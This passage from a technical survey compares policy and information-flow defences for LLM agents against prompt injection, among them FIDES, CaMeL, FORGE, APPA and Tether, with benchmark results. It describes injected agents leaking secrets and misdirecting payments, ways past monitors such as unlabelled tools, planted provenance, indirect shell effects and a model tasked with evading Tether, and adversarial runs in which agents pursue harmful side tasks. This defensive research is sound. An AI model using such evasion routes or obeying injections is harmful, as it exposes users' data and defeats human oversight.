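Later work suggests that noninterference is more practical than this choice implies. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value and every conversation with a model has a label. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including agents that generate and run code, and checked the proof in Lean. The theorem covers random model outputs but not information leaked by whether a program finishes.

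Garby and colleagues object that FIDES makes its exceptions hard to audit. A reviewer who sees that a yes/no answer passed a policy cannot tell from that run whether the answer was a harmless exception or a leak. Agents in LLMbda still need exceptions, but programmers must write them as explicit `endorse` commands.

### What the AgentDojo results measure

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks with prompt injections. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four settings: an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting and assumed the attacker knew which tools the agent had.

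Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, whose model sometimes inspected a variable that contained an injection. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either planner. The policies therefore provided the security, and the variables helped the agent complete more tasks under those policies.

Several choices affect how far this result extends:

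- The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. A company that labels its own data will not have a list of future attacks.
- They did not count attacks that only changed the agent's answer, such as an instruction to praise a particular destination. FIDES does not prevent these.
- For payments, they checked the label of the call but not the labels of its arguments. This policy would not stop a payment to an account number from an untrusted invoice if the user had asked the agent to pay that invoice.

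The paper also reports that FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than the basic planner with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more with its reasoning model o1. These are differences in percentage points, measured without attacks and averaged over the four settings. Both planners had the policy checks on:

| Planner | Tasks completed with GPT-4o | Tasks completed with o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 84% | 84% |
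| Basic, with checks | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, with checks | 50.0% | 60.8% |

FIDES completed about 19 per cent more tasks than the checked basic planner with GPT-4o and 37 per cent more with o1, but still far fewer than the unprotected agent. Results varied widely between settings. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 48 per cent of Slack tasks, against 20 per cent for the basic planner, but only 41 per cent of travel tasks, against 73. Many travel tools were allowed to run in an untrusted context anyway, so hiding text brought little benefit, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly.

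Some of the remaining failures are hard to avoid with these labels. In over 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on data the agent has to read. For example, a user may ask the agent to follow payment instructions in a file. The labels cannot distinguish this from an injection, because untrusted text determines the payment in both cases. A yes/no exception might help with simpler decisions, but the researchers left constrained decoding out of the evaluation, so they did not test type labels.

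AgentDojo's standard attacks are now too weak for this purpose. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran the Slack tasks on four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. All four resisted every attack, even without policy checks.

One of the systems in these tests was ELBA, which Zhou and colleagues developed themselves. In ELBA, an agent writes programs in Haskell and gives untrusted data to subagents. For a harder test, the researchers modified ELBA so that any subagent that received an injection treated it as its task. Without policies, 16 to 42 per cent of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With label policies, none succeeded in 2,940 runs, but the agents completed only 40 to 48 per cent of the users' tasks, down from 67 to 76 per cent. This is better evidence for the policies than the original tests, because the result did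 not depend on the model refusing the attacker's instructions.

### CaMeL and planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses the two-model pattern more strictly. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, explain that its main model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any untrusted data. For the vendor example, the program might look like this:

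```
doc = read_file("vendor_document")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", doc)
send_email(user, summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program, and the main model never sees the results. The vendor's document cannot add a step that opens the internal file, because the program is already complete. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks these records. The policies can be detailed, but the protection depends on someone writing a correct one for every tool.

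FIDES chooses one action at a time and can inspect a result when it needs to, though this results in a higher label. CaMeL cannot change its program in response to what it reads. Its main model can write branches in advance, but if the user asks the agent to complete the tasks listed in an email, the model cannot determine which tools those tasks will need.

Fixing the program in advance doesn't protect the data that passes through it. A correct program can still pay the wrong account if an attacker has altered the number on an invoice. False data can also decide which branch runs, which Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that use a computer by viewing the screen and clicking, where the main model has to plan for many possible screens. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with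 about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. The adapted agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of the strongest models, but an attacker could still steer it with a misleading button. A click has no fixed meaning, so it is hard to write a label policy for it.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking of implicit flows. The tracking can miss information that a program reveals by not taking a branch, as Fenton's machine can when classes can change. It also stops at the edge of the interpreter, so the untracked code around the interpreter can leak a little more information each time it reruns a program.

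CaMeL also completes fewer tasks when its policies are on. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it completed 13 to 17 of the 21 Slack tasks without policies but only 4 to 6 with them. ELBA completed 8 to 10 with its own policies, partly because its agents can choose new actions after reading data. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, Garby and colleagues found that an LLMbda agent with its checks on did about as well as CaMeL without policies. The LLMbda agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

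### Planning around the labels

The main model in FIDES is not shown the policies, so it may inspect a document it could have left hidden, with no warning that this will block a later payment. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRUDENTIA, which builds on FIDES by showing the model each tool's policy and the label of its own context. Before inspecting a variable, the model must explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

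PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. For example, if an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once, before the agent reads it, instead of approving ten separate calls.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparing FIDES with an unprotected agent is unfair, because a real product would ask the user to approve that agent's consequential actions. They therefore counted the tasks each system could complete without approvals. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 per cent of tasks, FIDES completed 50.1 per cent, and a basic agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2 per cent and FIDES 75.7 per cent, but PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals.

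These results assume that users approve harmless actions and catch harmful ones. People who see many requests may start to approve them without reading. Fewer requests should help, but when a user endorses an email with ten jobs, all of its text gets a trusted label, including any injection the user overlooks.

SPA, Girrens and Wang's system, checks labels before it runs anything. The model writes a complete plan, and a checker works out what label each value would have, including values in branches that may never run, so it can catch implicit flows that a run-time tracker would miss. If the plan breaks a policy, SPA stops without asking for a revision, because repeated feedback might help an unsafe plan get through.

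SPA also keeps labels on data that it saves for later requests. If an agent stores a vendor's invoice on Monday and the user asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday, the account number is still labelled untrusted. With the label checks on, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53 to 29 per cent, mainly because many legitimate plans use untrusted results in consequential actions. Better planning cannot avoid this conflict with the checks when the user's task requires such an action.

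Other systems try to let the agent continue after a refusal. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent work in separate branches, each with its own label, so untrusted text in one branch does not taint the others. All branches share a log of past events, so moving to another branch does not erase the record of what the agent has done. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes multi-CaMeL, which extends the separation of trusted instructions from tool data to several agents. It sends the two through different channels, so the data does not reach the next agent's planner as instructions.

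### Labels in Microsoft's agent software

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a similar experiment in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent. Microsoft worked with GitHub to provide the initial labels through the server that gives agents access to code repositories. The server marks content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. This rule is easy to apply, but it labels a stranger's bug report as trusted if an employee copies it into a private repository.

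Policies can also look up information that a processor does not have. In one example from Microsoft, the policy for posting a message gets the channel's member list from the chat service and checks whether every member is allowed to read the message. If some are not and the context is untrusted, the software prompts the user before sending it.

Such labels can catch ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. Suppose Alex's agent reads one email that only Alex and Priya may see and another that only Alex and Marco may see. Only Alex may see both emails, so the agent cannot send Marco a reply based on them without asking.

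The protection still depends on developers labelling their tools. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that Agent Framework treats results from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads web pages, a prompt injection on a page can trigger a payment without violating any policy. *APPA* gives unlabelled results a separate "unknown" status, so a missing label does not count as evidence that the data is safe.

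## FORGE, which judges a tool call by the events that led to it

FORGE (Formal Runtime Guarantee Enforcement), which Palumbo and colleagues built, records an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results as a graph, and queries the graph before each action runs. The graph preserves the order of events and shows which approvals the agent obtained. A FIDES label leaves out both, since it summarises where data came from and who may read it.

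### The event graph

Each event is a point in the graph, and an arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. A message from the language model depends on every message in its context. A tool result depends on the call that produced it. A message between two agents also connects their histories. Events with no path between them count as independent, even if one happened earlier.

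When an agent proposes a tool call, the following happens:

1. FORGE suspends the call and waits until the graph contains every event that may have influenced it.
2. It collects facts about the call, about who is making it, and about those earlier events.
3. It evaluates the policy. A denial always wins, even if another rule allows the call. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default that the developer chose.
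4. If FORGE blocks the call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else.

### The taint policy in Datalog

Developers write FORGE policies in Datalog, a logic language that began as a way to query databases. Each rule has a conclusion on the left of the `:-` sign and conditions on the right, with commas meaning "and". A policy for the vendor example has three parts:

```
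Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).

HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).

Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

The first part marks an event as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The second part marks events involving secrets in the same way, and the last rule denies any external send that has both marks.

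FORGE starts with the facts that v3 is untrusted input, v5 is sensitive input and v6 is an external send. The rules then produce these results:

| Event | Tainted | Has secret |
|---|---|---|
| v0 to v2: system message, request, first file call | No | No |
| v3: vendor's document | Yes, as untrusted input | No |
| v4: call to read the internal file | Yes, through v3 | No |
| v5: internal file | Yes, through v4 | Yes, as sensitive input |
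| v6: email to the outsider | Yes, through v3, v4 and v5 | Yes, through v5 |

All three conditions of the last rule hold for v6, so FORGE blocks the email. As with FIDES's basic planner, an email to the user would still go through, but a harmless acknowledgement to the vendor would not.

### Why Datalog suits this

The second `Tainted` rule is recursive, meaning it uses its own conclusion as a condition. This lets the policy follow influence through any number of steps. A policy limited to three steps would miss taint that arrived through more than three.

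Evaluation still ends, because the rules above can only add facts about existing events. Seven events can produce at most seven `Tainted` facts and seven `HasSecret` facts. Applying the rules in a different order produces the same final set of facts. For a fixed policy, the computation grows at most polynomially with the number of facts.

A rule that uses negation can contradict itself, for example by allowing an action only if the action is not allowed. FORGE prevents this by using a form of Datalog that forbids circular negation. The system must fully evaluate a condition before any rule can rely on that condition being false.

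### Rules about approvals and earlier steps

Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE with a coding agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code. The agent could not publish code until security scans had covered every edit. A simplified version of the policy is:

```
Covered(e) :- PassedScan(s), DependsOn(s, e).
Deny(x)    :- Publish(x), Edit(e), not Covered(e).
```

Suppose the agent edits one file, runs a scan that passes, edits a second file and tries to publish. The scan does not depend on the second edit, so FORGE blocks the attempt until the agent runs a new scan.

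Labels that combine only by joins cannot express this policy, because a join can only add restrictions and a passing scan has to remove one. A developer could add an exception that lowers the label after a scan, but other code would then have to track which edits each scan covered.

Approvals work in a similar way. In MALADE, a group of agents that studies the side effects of drugs, the policy required approval before an agent could query the US Food and Drug Administration's database. Approval in one session did not count in another. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. However, when FORGE blocked an agent, it returned an instruction to keep requesting approval until a request succeeded. The test shows that FORGE can enforce the order of steps, but gives little evidence of whether the approvals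 involved any real scrutiny.

A policy also has to specify what an approval covers. In Palumbo and colleagues' airline policy, any earlier confirmation from the user is enough, so a "yes" to one booking could authorise another. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) ties each confirmation to one exact call and to the current state of the database, and lets the agent use it only once. *Sapien* (2026) describes a stricter history policy that allows a call only if the whole sequence of calls so far fits a permitted pattern.

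### The guarantee and its two conditions

FORGE guarantees that if the policy denies an action, the action never runs. This holds under two conditions:

- **Complete mediation:** FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it has an effect.
- **Faithful observation:** the facts given to the policy correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the people or agents involved.

To meet the first condition, FORGE intercepts both tool calls in several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common Python libraries. Code that opens a network connection any other way bypasses it.

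The second condition is harder to check. Datalog treats any fact it cannot derive as false, so a missing fact is dangerous when a rule blocks actions on evidence of a threat. If a developer forgets to mark the vendor's document as untrusted, nothing in the example is tainted and the email at v6 goes through. A missing fact is usually only inconvenient when a rule requires a record of permission. If FORGE fails to record an approval, it blocks an action it should have allowed.

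Unnecessary arrows make the taint policy stricter, but they can make the scan policy looser. For example, a scan that examined only one folder could appear to cover every edit in the model's context.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested history policies on recorded runs from AgentDojo, which was also used to test FIDES. Five general rules, such as one requiring approval before a payment, flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks but also 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. Because the recordings contain no approvals, the rules flagged every action of a risky kind. Rules that checked where a payee's details came from were more selective, but an attacker could defeat a simple version by planting false evidence of the details' origin, which worked on 94 to 99 per cent of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged.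 The researchers prevented this by linking the details to the lookup that produced them.

Some facts are only estimates. A FORGE policy can ask a language model whether a message is confidential, but it must turn the answer into true or false. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, give an example with two messages whose probabilities of being confidential are 0.45 and 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, both count as harmless, and an agent may send out text based on both. Yet the probability that at least one is confidential could be as high as

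0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70.

Their system extends Datalog to calculate an upper bound on the probability of a violation, without assuming that errors are independent. But it assumes that an attacker cannot make the classifier fail more often, which is doubtful if the attacker writes the text being classified.

### Results on AgentDojo and other tests

In the first test, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini read a document with an injected instruction. The agent's prompt told it not to leak data, but it sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, the attack failed every time, and the agent still completed a harmless email task.

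Enforcement can also help an agent finish its work. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, average success across three models rose with FORGE from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on the shop tasks. FORGE blocked at least one call in 68 of the 600 airline trials, and the agent still succeeded in 52 of those 68.

For AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues wrote two policies. The label policy copies the rules of FIDES, which block consequential calls once the context contains untrusted text. The provenance policy instead examines individual arguments, checking whether the user requested this kind of action and whether the destination came from the user or a trusted record. In the vendor example, the user's address would pass, but the outsider's would fail because it appears only in the vendor's document.

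The provenance policy can also check a choice the agent makes. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the policy finds the largest file in the list and compares it with the agent's choice.

The table shows results with GPT-4o. All four versions repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself makes attacks less likely to succeed. The last column leaves out attacks that the benchmark counted as successful even though FORGE had blocked all the harmful calls.

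| Added defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, label policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The provenance policy completed almost twice as many tasks as the label policy and was about as secure. The tool filter, in which a model chooses the permitted tools from the user's request, completed more tasks than either but let more attacks through. The attacks that still succeeded against FORGE changed only the agent's final answer, for example by making it recommend the attacker's hotel. FORGE did not check final answers in these tests.

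This comparison covers two policies, not FORGE and the whole of FIDES. The agent read tool results directly, without the hidden variables that helped FIDES complete more tasks in its own tests. The provenance policy also has special rules for particular tools, so a different agent would need its own version.

With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median check took 0.72 milliseconds, including communication with the monitor. Average running time on τ²-bench rose by less than 7 per cent and model costs by less than 4 per cent. Denials add more overhead because the agent has to query the model again. On AgentDojo, the average run took 5.93 seconds without FORGE, 7.70 with the provenance policy and 10.18 with the label policy.

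### Errors in translating English into Datalog

Organisations usually write their policies in ordinary language, and FORGE includes a way to translate them into Datalog rules with a language model. It first divides the text into numbered requirements and links every rule to one of them. A model then describes each rule in English without seeing the original text, so that differences between the two become visible. The system also compares the policy's decisions on recorded runs with those of a model acting as a judge. It revises the rules until the decisions agree or it has attributed any disagreement to a mistake by the judge.

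Palumbo and colleagues translated the airline policy five times and tested each version on three new tasks, with five trials per task. Two versions succeeded in all 15 trials, as the handwritten policy did. The worst succeeded in 10, because it blocked a legitimate cancellation in every trial of one task.

Most of the failures occurred because the translations required an acceptable reason for every cancellation. The airline accepts several grounds for cancelling, and the customer's reason matters only if the claim rests on travel insurance. The recorded runs contained three attempted cancellations, all of which the judge considered improper, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the judge's verdicts perfectly. The translator and the judge also used the same underlying model, so both could make the same error and their results would still match.

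The same problem can go unnoticed when a policy has high coverage. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule medical policy into Cedar, an authorisation language from Amazon. On ordinary tasks, the Cedar policy blocked 94 to 100 per cent of the recorded runs that tried to write to a medical record. Mondl and colleagues treat this as evidence that their rules cover more of the medical policy than an earlier handwritten set. But they did not measure how much useful work an agent could still do, and a policy that blocks nearly every write may be unusable. Cedar also keeps no history, which makes it difficult to express rules about the order of actions.

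### APPA's tool contracts

*APPA* combines labels with a log of past effects. Each tool can have a contract that states:

- the label its result will add to the context
- the effects to log if the tool succeeds
- the conditions for using it, which may concern labels, past effects or outside approval.

Suppose a tool pays the vendor's current invoice. Its contract could require `prior(invoice_approved)` and `no_prior(invoice_paid)`. The tool could then run only after the invoice is approved, and it could not run again once the log contains a successful payment. These conditions check whether an event has happened, but unlike FORGE's graph, they do not trace influence from one event to another. APPA uses labels for that.

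APPA checks the label that the context would have after a call. This is important for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in one step, because if the monitor checked only the current label, the tool would email the file before the file's label reached the context. After the call, APPA checks the actual result before the model can read it.

When APPA blocks a call, it looks for permitted steps that would clear the block. Reading more data can never clear a block caused by a label, since labels only become more restrictive. A missing approval is easier to fix because the agent can get it. If the invoice has already been paid, only a specially authorised exception can clear the block, and it applies to one exact call.

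Developers can add contracts gradually, because the agent can keep using the "unknown" result of a tool without a label until an action needs the missing information. A trusted procedure called a cast then assigns a label, within a limit set in advance. For example, a cast might be allowed to label a web page as public but never as trusted. If no suitable cast exists, APPA blocks the action. This approach is safer than assuming data is trusted when no fact marks it as "untrusted", but a cast that assigns too permissive a label can still let a harmful action through.

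Contracts can be wrong too. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) points out that a malicious tool can have a harmless description, so it also examines what tools do when they run. Its rules use descriptions, system calls and observed effects, and they correctly judged 88 per cent of 16 test tools.

On 20 simulated office workflows, APPA completed 87 to 91 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and prompt, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Two versions of FIDES completed 36 to 46 per cent, and 26 to 35 per cent of attacks on them succeeded. But APPA's developers designed these workflows to test its features, and the FIDES policies they wrote omitted some required rules, such as sending a message only once. The gap was smaller on AgentThreatBench, a benchmark from outside the project. APPA again stopped every attack, and it completed more tasks than the better FIDES version with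 two of the three models, but not with the third.

Much of APPA's advantage came from helping agents recover. When its developers removed the suggested remedies, task completion on the office workflows with one model fell from 88 to 35 per cent, but security did not change. The log remains a weak point because it contains only the effects that tools report. If a payment goes through but the confirmation is lost, the log omits the payment, and the agent may pay the vendor twice.

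## Tether, which infers actions from system calls

FIDES, FORGE and APPA all depend on developers to describe what each tool does. That works for a tool that sends email, but a coding agent usually has a tool that runs any command the agent writes, and no description could list everything it might do. Tether (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a monitor built at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, observes each command's effects instead. It runs the command on a disposable copy of the file system, works out what the command did, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them.

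### Why the text of a command is not enough

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which follows instructions stored in the project's Makefile. In one project those instructions delete only files that the next build will recreate, but in another they delete the source code and its history. A monitor that reads only the command has to give the same verdict in both projects.

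Monitors that check tool calls have this problem too. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, tested several monitors on 190 short recordings of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. FIDES and two other monitors that check tool calls detected 34 to 40 per cent of the violations and missed nearly all of those in which a harmless-looking command indirectly caused the forbidden effect. ActPlane, which works inside the operating system, detected 77 per cent of the violations.

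The operating system is a good place to monitor an agent's actions because programs must go through it to affect anything outside their own memory. They do this with system calls, which are requests such as opening a file, writing to it or sending data over a network. A command's system calls show which files it opened and which computers it contacted, even if the command's text reveals nothing about its effects.

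### Running a command before allowing it

When an agent proposes a command, the following happens:

1. Tether places a temporary layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but any changes it makes go into the layer.
2. The command runs while a tracing program records its system calls.
3. If the command tries to contact another computer, a local proxy holds the request. Tether checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards the request or drops it.
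4. Tether translates the system calls into a short list of actions, such as `copy` or `uploadNet`, and checks them against the policy.
5. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards the layer.

The layer builds on *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which deals with software whose inner workings its users cannot see. Network requests need a separate check because discarding the layer cannot bring back data that has already left the machine. So if Tether forwards a request and then refuses a later action in the same command, it can undo the file changes but not the request.

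### One upload allowed, the next refused

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the system with two files. `servers.csv` is a sensitive company inventory, and `report.txt` is a public status report. The agent may read the inventory and may upload reports to GitHub, a site for sharing code, but it must not send the inventory there. It proposes three commands:

| Step | What the command does | Inferred action | Label of the report afterwards | Decision |
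|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uploads the report | `uploadNet(report.txt, api.github.com)` | Public | Allowed |
| 2 | Copies the inventory over the report | `copy(servers.csv, report.txt)` | Sensitive | Allowed |
| 3 | Uploads the report again | `uploadNet(report.txt, api.github.com)` | Sensitive | Refused |

The commands in steps 1 and 3 are identical, so a fixed list of permitted commands would allow both or neither. Tether can tell them apart because step 2 changed the report's label. Step 2 itself is harmless, since the data stays on the machine.

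The label also follows the data through any number of intermediate copies. Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon, instead searches a log of past events and needs a separate pattern for each possible chain of copies. If an agent had three ways to copy a file, covering chains of up to four copies would take

3 + 3² + 3³ + 3⁴ = 120 patterns.

FORGE uses recursive rules to avoid this problem in its event graph. Labels avoid it here because each copy passes on everything the next check needs.

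### The security state and three of its rules

Tether's security state has three parts, S = (T, P, σ):

- T is the context taint, the combined label of everything the agent has read.
- P is the agent's privilege, either User or Admin.
- σ is a map that gives the label of every file and network host. It can label a file's size and location separately from its contents.

In the policy that Sistla and colleagues tested, each label has a confidentiality level (Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret) and an integrity level (Trusted < Untrusted).

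Tether has 11 kinds of action, each with a fixed rule for updating the state. Three of the rules are, for the contents of files *f* and *g*:

read(*f*) : T′ = T ⊔ σ(*f*)

write(*f*) : σ′(*f*) = σ(*f*) ⊔ T

copy(*f*, *g*) : σ′(*g*) = σ(*f*) ⊔ loc(*g*)

Here loc(*g*) is the label for the location of the folder that holds *g*, which is Public in the example. Reading a file puts its contents in the model's context, so the context taint rises. Anything the agent writes after that could contain what it has read, so the file it writes to also gets the context taint. Copying moves data without showing it to the model, so it changes the label of the destination file but not the context taint. FIDES gets a similar benefit when its main model passes on a variable without reading it.

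After step 2, the agent's context taint T is still Public, so it can upload a different public file. But if it displays the inventory on screen, T rises to Sensitive and the policy blocks every upload to GitHub, even of public files. The policy has no declassification action, so T cannot fall again during the session.

A file's label can become less restrictive. When a copy overwrites a file, the new label replaces the old one instead of joining with it, because the old contents are gone. If the agent overwrites the report with a public template, the report becomes Public again, and the agent can upload it as long as the agent has not read the inventory.

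### The upload rule and the 24-rule policy

The rule that refuses step 3 looks like this, with some names simplified:

```
rule limit_uploads: on uploadNet(file, host)
  if (Taint ⊔ σ[file]).C ⊑ Public or host in ApprovedHosts
  then allow else deny
```

`.C` selects the confidentiality component of the label, and ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than". At step 3, the context taint is Public and the report is Sensitive. Their join is Sensitive, which is more restrictive than Public, and GitHub is not on the list of approved hosts in this example. Both conditions fail, so the rule blocks the upload.

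The full policy for the tests has 24 rules. Seven control reading, writing and copying on the machine, six protect system files, ten cover the network, and one prevents the agent from gaining administrator privileges after it has read sensitive or untrusted data. The full policy sets different limits for different destinations:

| Destination of an upload | Most confidential data allowed |
|---|---|
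| The local machine | Secret |
| The application's own services, such as its database | Sensitive |
| Other hosts declared for the task | Internal |
| Blocked or undeclared hosts | None |

Sistla and colleagues do not apply Tether to email, but these rules imply a limitation in the vendor example. Tether's destinations are hosts, and an email to the user may pass through the same mail server as an email to the outsider. The policy would then treat the two emails alike, whereas FIDES can compare the recipient's address with the people allowed to read the data. System calls show much more about an action than machine words do, but Tether's destinations are still less specific than an email tool's arguments.

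### What Lean proves about the policy

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language inside the proof checker Lean. The definition that the monitor runs is therefore also the one in the proofs, so nobody has to show separately that the monitor's code matches its specification. They proved four properties that hold for every policy and every lattice of labels:

- Adding a permissive rule never overrides a denial.
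- If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can allow an action that the second denies.
- The order in which the author lists the rules makes no difference.
- A refused action does not change any label, the context taint or the agent's privilege.

The second property lets a company write a policy that every team must include, while each team adds its own restrictions. Combining policies is simpler in Tether than on a tagged processor, where two micro-policies may assign different tags to the same result. Tether's policies can only allow or refuse an action, and they all use the same rules for changing labels.

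The researchers also proved seven invariants, statements that remain true however long the agent runs, for the 24-rule policy:

| Invariant | What the policy guarantees |
|---|---|
| No secret access | Secret data never enters the context of an agent that starts without any |
| No tainted escalation | An agent that has read Sensitive, Secret or Untrusted data cannot gain privileges |
| System integrity | The agent cannot change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions |
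| No tainted protected edits | After reading such data, the agent cannot change any protected file except caches |
| No exfiltration | Secret data stays local, and Sensitive data reaches only local hosts and the application's services |
| Host blocklist | No data goes to a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | If the task has a list of permitted hosts, the agent cannot contact any others outside the local network and the application's services |

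To prove the first invariant, suppose the context taint is at most Sensitive before a step. Nine of the eleven actions leave the taint unchanged. The other two, reading a file and receiving data from the network, can raise it, but the policy blocks both if the source is Secret. If the policy allows the action, the new taint is the join of two labels that are each at most Sensitive, so it is also at most Sensitive. The invariant therefore holds after the step and, by induction, after any number of steps. The complete proof also has to show that labels follow the data, so that secret contents cannot reach the context through a copy with a lower label.

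For each invariant, a language model looks for a proof or for a sequence of actions that breaks it. Lean checks the result, so an error by the model cannot produce a false theorem. But like backward refinement, the invariants only rule out behavior, so a policy that refused every action would satisfy all seven.

They also depend on the initial labels, and the benchmark policy treats any file or host that matches no labelling rule as public and trusted.

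### Inferring actions from system calls

The proofs start from a list of actions and do not show that the list is correct. To produce it, Tether keeps a record of the files each process has read, and passes this record on when one process sends data to another. The record determines how Tether interprets the next step:

| Files the process has read | What it does next | Inferred action |
|---|---|---|
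| None | Writes to a file | `write` |
| One | Writes to another file | `copy` |
| Several | Writes to another file | `concatenate` |
| One or more | Prints output for the agent | `read`, once for each file |
| None | Sends data over the network | `sendNet` |
| One or more | Sends data over the network | `uploadNet`, once for each file |

System calls show that a process read one file and wrote another, but not what it did with the data in between. Tether therefore assumes that everything the process read may have influenced everything it wrote afterwards. If a script reads a secret file and then writes today's date to a log, the log gets the secret file's label.

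This can block harmless work. Suppose an agent recursively searches a whole disk for the name of a function. The search program opens every file it can, including any that hold passwords, and prints only the lines that match. Tether detects that the process read thousands of files and then printed something, so it infers that the agent read them all. If one of the files is Secret, the policy refuses the command. If the most confidential file is only Sensitive, the search may go through, but the agent can't upload anything to an outside host for the rest of the session. Sistla and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of monitoring by system calls.

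Word tags could be more precise, although nobody has tested them on this problem. Under the explicit-flow rules described earlier, a PUMP would tag the words of each file separately, and the printed lines would have only the tags of the files they came from. The absence of a match still reveals a little about the other files, and a policy that tracked this implicit flow would again taint the output with their tags.

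The researchers tested the inference by fuzzing, which means running it on many automatically generated cases. Each case starts as a plan for moving labelled data between files. One program turns the plan directly into the correct list of actions. Another turns the plan into real commands, choosing at random among the many ways an operating system can carry out each step, and Tether infers a second list from the system calls those commands make. If the two lists lead to different decisions or labels, the inference has a bug.

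The researchers also asked a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to get past the monitor in a small simulated environment. Each of the ten tasks involved either sending out a confidential file or changing a protected one. The attacks succeeded 40 per cent of the time against an early version and never against the third, after the researchers had fixed the gaps they found. This is useful evidence, but it covers only the mechanisms that the fuzzer and the attacking model tried, and a second model discarded any action outside the part of the system that Tether models.

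The trusted computing base is large. It includes the operating system's kernel, the tracing program, the temporary layer, the proxy, the inference code and Lean. On LoStar, by contrast, the hardware still protected much of the data even if an attacker took over the kernel.

### Results on recorded runs

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, a benchmark of 88 system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena, a benchmark of more than 340 software-engineering tasks in realistic production environments. In the harmless runs, an agent did only its assigned task, while in the adversarial runs it also carried out a harmful side task. The researchers used the same rules throughout, but set the labels and lists of permitted files and hosts for each task from its description, without using any information about the side tasks.

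They compared Tether with auto mode, the monitor in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which uses a language model to judge proposed commands. Auto mode takes the place of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of those. The comparison used an open-source version of auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions:

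| Monitor | Adversarial runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

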